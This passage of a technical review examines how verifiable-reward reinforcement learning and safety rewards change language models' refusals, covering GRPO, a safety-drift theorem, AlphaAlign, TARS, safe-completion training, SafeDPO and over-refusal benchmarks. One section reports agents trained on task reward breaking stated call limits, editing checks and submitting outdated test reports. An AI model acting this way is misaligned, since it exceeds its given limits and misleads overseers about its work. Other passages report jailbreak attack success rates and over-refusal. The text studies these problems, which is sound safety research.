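In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, whereas preference losses mostly train on existing answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final number with the known solution, and for code it runs a set of tests. These tasks contain no harmful requests, so it isn't obvious that RLVR should affect refusals.

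### How GRPO works

Most research on RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. The model first writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. The check gives each answer i a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and GRPO then computes the answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

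Here r̄ is the average of the group's rewards and sd is their standard deviation. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight, the size Latif and colleagues used in a GRPO run.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of a passing answer | Advantage of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |

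If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and it learns the most per answer from rare successes and rare failures.

GRPO then changes the weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(q_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(q_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

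The ratio q_{i,t} is the current probability of token t in answer y_i, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Increasing q_{i,t}A_i makes every token of a passing answer more likely and every token of a failing answer less likely, whether or not that token affected the result. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, this term stops encouraging a token in a passing answer once the token is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

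PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the LLaMA-7B comparison, clips its updates in the same way, but it trains a second network to estimate the advantages. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares the answers with each other.

### Why mathematics could affect refusals

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on algebra problems can also change how it responds to a request for malware. The reward does not correct that change, because the training never samples an answer to such a request.

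There are also reasons to expect the effect to be small. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model already writes, whereas SFT may train it on text it would almost never have produced. The rewards also put little direct pressure on refusals. A refusal to solve an equation would earn no reward, but an instruct model refuses so rarely on these tasks that the samples contain hardly any refusals to discourage.

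RLVR might also affect safety through the reasoning it encourages. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at four sizes with reasoning mode off and on, a switch that leaves the weights unchanged. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model, 31.7% to 40.8% for the next, 16.4% to 18.9% for the third and 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, though the last increase could be due to chance. If RLVR leads a model to reason at greater length, it could increase unsafe answers in the same way.

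### A theorem about safety drift

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without reducing safety. They support this with a theorem about safety drift, the change in the probability of a safe answer.

The theorem treats each answer to a prompt x as following one of a finite number of paths. A path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. Under the reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference model with each path reweighted by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), as in the formula in the first section. The safety drift at that optimum is

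$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the paths that earn the reward tend to be safer, and negative if they tend to be less safe. Cho and colleagues present the absolute value of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the drift, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal, so the formula also gives the drift's direction.

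In the earlier example, a model refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for complying, a reward of 0 for refusing and β = 1, the covariance is −0.155 and the average weight is 1.17. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a drift of −0.13, so the refusal rate falls from 90% to 77%, the same result as before.

If safety and success are statistically independent across the reference model's paths, the covariance is zero and so is the drift. Cho and colleagues consider this the normal case for a well-designed checkable reward, such as one that is zero outside its target task. They prove that without independence, the drift is at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the optimal policy has moved from the reference model.

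This second bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q before training, and the penalty is so weak that the optimal policy always solves it. The bound is then √(1/q − 1). If the model solved the problem 90% of the time before training, safety could change by up to 33 percentage points. If it solved the problem half the time or less, the bound is at least 100 points, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

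Cho and colleagues used very weak penalties in their experiments, setting β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Even at 0.001, a path that always succeeds gets e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of one that always fails.

### What the theorem leaves out

Like the reweighting formula it is based on, the theorem covers only the prompts in the training set, so it predicts nothing about harmful requests when a model is trained on mathematics. If developers added harmful requests to the training set and gave every answer to them a reward of zero, all the weights w(r) would be equal and the theorem would predict no drift.

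The theorem holds on the mathematics problems themselves, but this is unimportant because nobody expected safety to change there. Nearly every answer to an algebra problem is safe, whether right or wrong, so there is almost no variation in safety to correlate with success. Any loss of refusals would come through the shared weights, which the theorem doesn't model.

The argument also doesn't depend on a program checking the answers. Any reward with the same kind of penalty, including one from a learned reward model, leads to the same reweighting. The effect on safety depends on whether the reward is correlated with safety. Since a checkable reward can be strongly correlated with safety and a learned one might not be, the theorem doesn't support the paper's conclusion that verifiability is what protects a model.

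### Six models and five datasets

The experiments are more informative, because they measure answers to harmful requests. Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with the models those were trained from. They trained three of the RLVR models themselves and took the other three from other projects. For comparison, they tested two models that other groups had made by applying SFT to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Every model in the study belongs to the Qwen2.5 family.

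The 1,418 test prompts came from five datasets of unsafe requests: BeaverTails (1,000 prompts), I-CoNa (178 about hate speech), I-Controversial (40 about divisive subjects), I-PhysicalSafety (100 about physical danger) and Q-Harm (100 harmful questions). One classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and HarmBench's classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not.

On average across all model pairs, RLVR lowered the harmfulness score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). SFT raised the score by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety and that SFT damages it.

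The average for RLVR hides a split in the results. The table gives the change in each model's share of harmful answers, in percentage points. The last column weights each dataset by its number of prompts.

| Starting model and training | BeaverTails | I-CoNa | I-Controversial | I-PhysicalSafety | Q-Harm | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, GRPO on maths | +2.1 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +10.0 | +4.0 | +2.6 |
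| Math-7B, GRPO on maths | −10.0 | −10.7 | −10.3 | +2.4 | −3.4 | −8.8 |
| Math-7B, REINFORCE++ on maths | −24.6 | −7.3 | −10.0 | −6.0 | −20.0 | −20.4 |
| 7B Instruct, GRPO on code | +0.6 | +0.2 | +2.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 7B Instruct, GRPO on maths | +2.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 | +7.0 | −1.0 | +2.3 |
| 32B Instruct, GRPO on maths | +5.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| 32B Instruct, SFT (OpenThinker) | +17.6 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +19.0 | +23.0 | +15.2 |
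| 32B Instruct, SFT (s1.1) | +40.4 | +13.5 | +25.0 | +13.0 | +35.0 | +34.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before training. The other four RLVR models all became somewhat more harmful, by an average of 2.4 points (margin of error about 1.5). For the 32B model, harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well outside the margin of error. The paper's statistical test couldn't reveal these increases because it pooled all six pairs.

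The two improved models may not have learned to refuse, either. The larger improvement came from the run with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm. After that run, HarmBench's classifier judged 38.0% of answers to BeaverTails prompts harmful, down from 62.6%, but the harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. The model also scored lower on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, than it had before training, so it may have become worse at producing usable answers of any kind.

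The comparison with SFT has a different weakness: the models differ in both training data and developer, so the gap in safety can't be attributed to the objective. The two SFT models learned from long worked solutions in OpenThoughts-114k and a curated set for s1.1, while the RLVR models trained on standard mathematics problems or code. For the paper's own runs, the main text lists the training problems as GSM8K, but the appendix lists them as MATH.

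The SFT models also learned far more. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, their accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%. The 32B model with RLVR reached 16.7%, one more problem solved, and its scores on the easier benchmarks rose by less than a point, yet it still became measurably less safe. A model that training has barely changed should keep most of its refusals under any objective, so this comparison does not show how much safety RLVR would preserve if it improved reasoning as much as SFT did.

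One result from outside the Qwen family suggests that mathematics alone has little effect. Among the versions of Olmo 3 7B that received reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, the mathematics version did slightly better than the base model on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, Latif and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to 39.2% of prompts, compared with 35.4% for the base model, a difference barely small enough to be due to chance. The instruction-following version was again the safest, at 13.9%, and the general-chat version was the least safe, at 59.3%. The code version was at 32.8%. However, these models started with few refusals that training could remove. Latif and colleagues also prompted the base model with plain text and the others in a chat format, which may account for part of the differences.

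### Rewards that pay for breaking a rule

A checkable reward can measure perfectly whether a model completed a task without measuring how the model did it. Shen (2026) built tasks to study this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one, an agent must complete computing jobs locally or by calling an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. The reward measures the work completed. Shen verified that the agent could always reach the task's goal within the limit, and that exceeding it could earn more reward than any strategy that stayed within it.

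Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on this reward alone, and trained a second copy with 1 subtracted from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule. Each model then made 48 attempts under the limit and 48 with a higher limit:

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
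| Work completed under the limit (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed with a higher limit (0 to 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model better at the work but also much more likely to break a rule stated in its instructions. A developer who measured only task performance would have seen steady progress. The penalty for breaking the rule prevented nearly all the violations with little harm to legitimate work. It was less effective when added after the model had already learned to break the rule. After further training with the penalty, that model still broke the rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 after the same training without it.

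Cho and colleagues' formula predicts this outcome when safety and reward are negatively correlated. Here the conflict between them is in the training prompts themselves, so the formula applies directly. This case also shows that the independence of safety and reward is an assumption about particular tasks, which developers would have to check for each one.

The conflicts don't need to be common in the training data. When only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, the model at first learned to commit them more slowly than a model trained only on such tasks. After 128 updates, it broke the limit for profit in 97.9% of attempts. In a second kind of task, the agent repaired software and then published a test report, which determined the reward. The model learned to raise its score by changing the checks or submitting outdated reports, which is reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the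 developers didn't intend). Meanwhile, its repairs got worse.

Some evidence suggests that these habits carry over to new tasks. Shen took the models trained on resource limits and tested them on a workflow outside their training, in which they had to renew reports and approvals when the rules changed. Across four versions of the workflow, including one in a warehouse and one in financial settlement, the share of attempts completed without a violation fell from 55% before training to 39% after training on the task reward. On a more complicated workflow, the share hardly changed.

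The study has clear limits as evidence about refusals. It used one small model with deliberately constructed conflicts, and it measured violations of working rules, not whether the models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

Shen cites two Anthropic studies that connect reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. In the first, published in November 2025, reward hacking generalised to broader misalignment. In the second, from August 2026, a model learned harmful actions in pursuit of its task reward. Both used production training environments, so the problem isn't confined to tasks that researchers design to be exploitable. Reinforcement learning can also erode refusals directly if it rewards harmful compliance. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that earlier training in good character slowed this erosion but didn't prevent it.

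### Safety scores at each stage

Open training pipelines show what RLVR does as the last of several stages, when models have already learned to refuse. The table gives the developers' own average safety scores (higher is better), from Lambert and colleagues for Tülu 3 and from *Olmo 3* for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. The developers evaluated the two families separately, so scores are comparable only within a row.

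| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

For all three Tülu 3 models, the safety average changed less during RLVR than it fell during DPO. The 8B and 70B models lost 1.7 and 0.7 points during RLVR, and the 405B model gained 1.2. Lambert and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages, so the differences may be noise. The 405B model is the more useful case because its score on the MATH benchmark rose substantially, from 59.9 to 67.3, with no loss of safety. The 70B model's MATH score rose by less than a point, so its stable safety average is weaker evidence that a model can learn at this stage without becoming less safe.

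Both Olmo 3 reasoning models became safer during reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues found the same for the 7B model using different prompts and a different judge. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 12.2% after DPO to 7.6% after reinforcement learning on SORRY-Bench, and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. Unlike the developers, they found more unsafe answers after DPO than before it.

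The largest change came from extending the 32B model's run from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same dataset. The model's safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and its refusals on WildJailbreak also rose sharply. The developers explain the extra training in terms of reasoning and instruction-following, but they don't explain the gain in safety.

Practice in following precise instructions is one possible cause. The dataset covers instruction-following and general conversation as well as mathematics and code, and the model's score on IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 over the same period. Among the Olmo 3 models that received reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, the one trained on instruction-following was also by far the safest. Tülu 3 casts some doubt on this explanation, because its RLVR stage also included instruction-following but its safety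 scores hardly changed. However, the 8B model's score on IFEval, a similar test, rose by only 1.3 points in that stage, so it may not have learned enough to affect safety noticeably.

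## Rewarding refusals or rewarding safe answers

Training on mathematics and code changes refusals only as a side effect. Developers can also include harmful requests in reinforcement learning and score the answers directly. They can reward the model for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, or they can reward answers for being safe and useful, whether or not they are refusals.

### A checkable reward for refusing

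Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, made refusal something a program can check. The model first writes a short assessment of whether the request is safe and then gives its answer. If it decides to refuse, its instructions tell it to use a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r(y) + R_h(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

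V_f is 1 if the output has the required layout, and V_r is 1 if the answer matches a phrase on a list of refusals. Otherwise each is 0. The weights r_f and r_a are positive, so a refusal gains r_a on a harmful prompt and loses r_a on a harmless one. R_h is a helpfulness bonus for non-refusals on harmless prompts. A reward model scores several answers to the same prompt, and any non-refusal that scores above their average earns the bonus in proportion to the difference.

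The method needs only one label per prompt, harmful or harmless, and no examples of safety reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained three instruct models with PPO for fewer than 200 steps and compared them with the original models and with versions trained to give stock refusals. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildGuardTest, which includes jailbreaks, and under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The last column comes from CoCoNot, whose harmless questions resemble ones a model should decline.

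| Model | ASR, WildGuardTest | ASR, PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.6% | 67.7% | 88.9% |
| with stock refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| with AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% | 10.8% | 88.9% |
| with stock refusals | 3.8% | 7.6% | 84.4% |
| with AlphaAlign | 2.4% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.1% | 44.4% | 96.3% |
| with stock refusals | 3.6% | 0.2% | 87.3% |
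| with AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign made all three models much harder to attack, and each answered a share of harmless prompts 5 to 7 points higher than the version trained on stock refusals. The claim that it also reduces over-refusal compared with the original model is weaker, because the two smaller models improved by 2.4 points but the 7B model got worse by 3.2. Zhang and colleagues also report gains in mathematical reasoning, yet Llama's score on GSM8K fell by 8.3 points.

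On harmful prompts, complete instructions for a crime and a harmless explanation of why the crime is dangerous both earn no reward for accuracy, because neither is a refusal. The reward therefore does not encourage the model to give answers that are both useful and safe.

Recent papers still use rewards that depend on the prompt's label. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses GPT-4o to reward successful refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds three rewards on harmless prompts: one for recognising that the request is harmless, one for answering consistently with that reasoning, and one for usefulness.

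### A reward for harmless answers

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, reward the harmlessness of the answer itself. Their recipe, TARS, starts with light SFT on about 3,600 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 and continues with GRPO. The reward is

$$r = r_f\cdot\begin{cases} r_s(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\ r_n(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}\qquad r_s(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(y)<0.1\\ 1-m(y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

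Here r_f is 1 if the reasoning has the right format and 0 otherwise. The harm score m(y), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the highest score a moderation classifier gives the final answer in any category. The term r_n is a general reward model's rating of how well the answer completes the task, also scaled between 0 and 1.

If the reward measures only harm, a refusal of a harmful prompt earns the highest score, but so does any other harmless reply. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how to make a Molotov cocktail and could reply that cocktails are sweet. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests too, because refusing everything is the easiest way to maximize such a reward.

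They prevented this by mixing in ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that look dangerous. They trained on 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A higher share made the model safer, but it also refused more often and reasoned more briefly. The mix of prompts therefore sets the balance between safety and over-refusal, even with the same reward formula.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct separately with TARS, SFT, DPO with an added SFT term, and reinforcement learning without reasoning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. They measured safety with four attacks on HarmBench requests, and over-refusal with the safe prompts in XSTest. TARS had the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal, and reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning.

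With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the PAIR attack succeeded against 5.6% of the TARS model's answers and 27.0% of the SFT model's, counting only answers where the reasoning finished normally. The corresponding rates for GCG were 7.2% and 17.3%. GCG also stopped the TARS model from finishing its reasoning in 31% of cases, compared with 8% for the SFT model, but the TARS model was still safer in those cases. The gap between the models may partly reflect the SFT model's training data, since it imitated DeepSeek-R1's answers and could be only about as safe as they were.

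TARS still refuses some harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that it refuses more of them than a newer method that scores the reasoning and the answer separately.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

TARS rewards only safety on prompts labeled harmful and only usefulness on all others. This is a problem for dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues designed safe-completion training for these cases. It scores every answer to a safety-related prompt on both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI states in its GPT-5 system card that all the GPT-5 models use safe-completion training.

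The training has two stages. In the SFT stage, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of content, and produces reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, without seeing the policy. The examples use three response modes:

- A direct answer, for requests that pose no material risk.
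- A safe completion, which gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail, for content that the policy restricts but doesn't ban.
- A refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model can't help and suggests alternatives.

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer i, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i\cdot s_i$$

The safety score s_i is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h_i, also between 0 and 1, is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a good alternative. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because it does neither.

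OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific instructions. The prompt still matters, because the model should refuse even permitted information to a user who states an intention to cause harm.

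### One request, three possible answers

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question and the model samples three answers. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The table compares three ways of rewarding them. The refusal reward follows AlphaAlign with r_a = 1, without the format reward or helpfulness bonus. The TARS rows apply TARS's formula to the same scores.

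| Reward | Full answer | Flat refusal | General guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, h × s | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal reward, prompt labelled harmful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal reward, prompt labelled harmless | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| TARS, prompt labelled harmful | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| TARS, prompt labelled harmless | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only the product reward makes general guidance the single best answer. The other two rewards depend on the label assigned to an ambiguous prompt. If the label is harmful, AlphaAlign gives the highest reward to the refusal, while TARS gives the refusal and the guidance the same reward. If the label is harmless, TARS gives the highest reward to the full answer, and AlphaAlign would too once its helpfulness bonus is included.

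A weakness of the product is that the full answer gets twice the reward of the flat refusal, although it is much less safe. If the model never samples the general guidance, training will push it towards the full answer. This problem doesn't arise for severe violations, because their safety score is 0 and any refusal with some helpfulness scores higher. For borderline violations, the outcome depends on whether the model can produce a good safe alternative, which is one reason the SFT stage matters.

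### Results by intent

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The controlled pair mentioned earlier used a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The other pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so comparing them shows how deployed models changed but can't isolate the cause.

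The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. About two-thirds concerned illicit behavior, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders classified the user's intent from the prompt alone, then judged each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. They rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

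| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points |
| Malicious | Similar | Up more than 1 point | Up 10 points |

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety where intent was unclear, as its designers hoped, but it did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests about illicit behavior.

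The helpfulness scale for malicious prompts gives a flat refusal 1 point, a reply that adds safety education 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points by refusing more constructively, which is what the training rewards. That may be better for users, but it makes the large gain on these prompts less impressive, because a higher score doesn't mean the model does more of what malicious users ask.

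Safe-completion training also made the remaining unsafe answers less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

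When asked the pyrotechnics question, which o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 declined to give currents, resistances or misfire calculations. It pointed instead to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

### Safety as a constraint

A product lets extra helpfulness make up for some loss of safety, but a constraint rules out unsafe answers however helpful they are. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the objective

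$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\quad\text{subject to } c(x,y)\le 0 \text{ for every answer } y \text{ the model can give}$$

The reward r measures helpfulness, and the cost c is positive if the answer is unsafe. The best policy gives unsafe answers zero probability and reweights the safe ones by exp(r/β), as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the three-answer example, labeling the full answer "unsafe" would eliminate it, and the general guidance would score higher than the refusal on helpfulness.

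SafeDPO approximates this policy with preference pairs, using a label for whether each answer is safe. It keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The loss on the resulting pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)]-(h_l-h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

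Here h_w and h_l are safety labels, not helpfulness scores. Each is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Apart from these labels and Δ, the formula is the DPO loss. Δ is an extra margin that applies only when a safe answer is paired with an unsafe one.

The extra margin delays the fading of DPO's updates, the problem that motivated DOOR. When a pair's margin reaches 5, ordinary DPO has almost stopped training on it, but Δ = 10 keeps the weight of the update at σ(5), or 0.993. Likelihood displacement can still occur.

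Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared it with several alternatives. The table shows some of the results on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SafeRLHF is a reinforcement learning method that limits how harmful answers are on average instead of forbidding every unsafe one.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
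|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs ranked by helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest method, but it refused about three to four times as many harmless prompts as SafeRLHF or DPO trained on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict constraint, which makes the model cautious about borderline requests. Labelling answers instead of prompts therefore isn't enough to prevent over-refusal.

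Most of SafeDPO's gain in safety came from rearranging the data. SafeDPO was already very safe with the margin Δ set to 0, which makes its loss identical to DPO's. Adding the margin to ordinary DPO didn't produce comparable safety. SafeDPO's guarantee of zero unsafe answers applies only to the theoretical optimum, and an automated cost model still rated about 3% of the trained model's answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts as harmful.

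### Dependence on graders and policies

A reward for safe answers depends on the accuracy of its graders. In the three-answer example, if the safety grader missed the danger in the full answer and scored it 0.7, that answer would receive the highest reward. A refusal reward requires correct labels for the prompts, but it doesn't require judging how dangerous each new answer is. Checking for a refusal phrase also takes much less compute than grading safety and is harder to get wrong.

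Graders can misjudge helpfulness as well. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods compared, but five human annotators who read answers to 100 of the test questions gave it 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.868 for the SFT model it started from. For safety, they gave SafeDPO 0.943 and the SFT model 0.43. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gives safer answers higher scores for helpfulness.

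The safety score also depends on how the policy is worded. If a developer decides that general information about a crime is acceptable, it will record fewer violations even if the model's answers don't change. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by asking people to judge answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. So the advantage doesn't depend on OpenAI's own definition of harm.

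Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI hasn't published the ChatGPT prompts or the two controlled models. The controlled comparison replaced both the SFT examples and the reinforcement learning reward, so it is evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it can't show how much the product formula contributed.

### Why refusal rates become less informative

A refusal rate describes a model's behavior poorly if the model can respond to a risky request with partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, in matched sets that kept the task constant and varied the biological risk of the target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. At the highest risk level, nine of the 18 frontier models showed a pattern of hedging but still helping, which a refusal rate does not capture.

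They also used Youden's J to measure how well each model distinguished between risk levels. Here, J is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

The problem is greater for agents, which act as well as answer. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out a legitimate task while using more access than the user granted. A score that records only refusal or compliance would count this as correct.

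### An independent test of safe completion

In July 2026, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues released *OpenSafeIntent*, a public benchmark for the behavior that safe-completion training is meant to produce. It has 115 sets of seven prompts, 805 in total. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the model's answer is more likely to reflect the user's apparent intent than the topic.

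The benchmark's utility score closely resembles OpenAI's reward. It multiplies helpfulness, rescaled from 0 to 1, by a safety score of either 0 or 1. The average across 20 models and all three kinds of intent was 0.42. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both at 0.50. Even an ideal model wouldn't score 1, because malicious prompts leave little room for a useful safe answer.

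GPT-5.4's lead is consistent with the benefits that OpenAI reports, but it is weak evidence for the training method because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.4 also wrote the benchmark's prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, graded all the answers.

The results for dual-use prompts challenge one part of the approach. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers by how the model handled the request, leaving aside the few refusals:

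| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

High-level answers, which OpenAI's second response mode calls for, were unsafe more than half the time. Leaving out the steps didn't remove the risk, because an answer could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Models did much better when they changed the task to a safer one and helped with that. They were also less consistently safe when asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when asked for plans or procedures.

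The table doesn't prove that reframing causes the difference. Models may choose a high-level answer for the most dangerous prompts and a direct one for milder prompts, which would make the high-level answers look worse. The grader is also least reliable on dual-use prompts. In a check on 120 prompts, its harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the human average by 0.78 points on dual-use prompts and by about 0.2 on benign and malicious ones.

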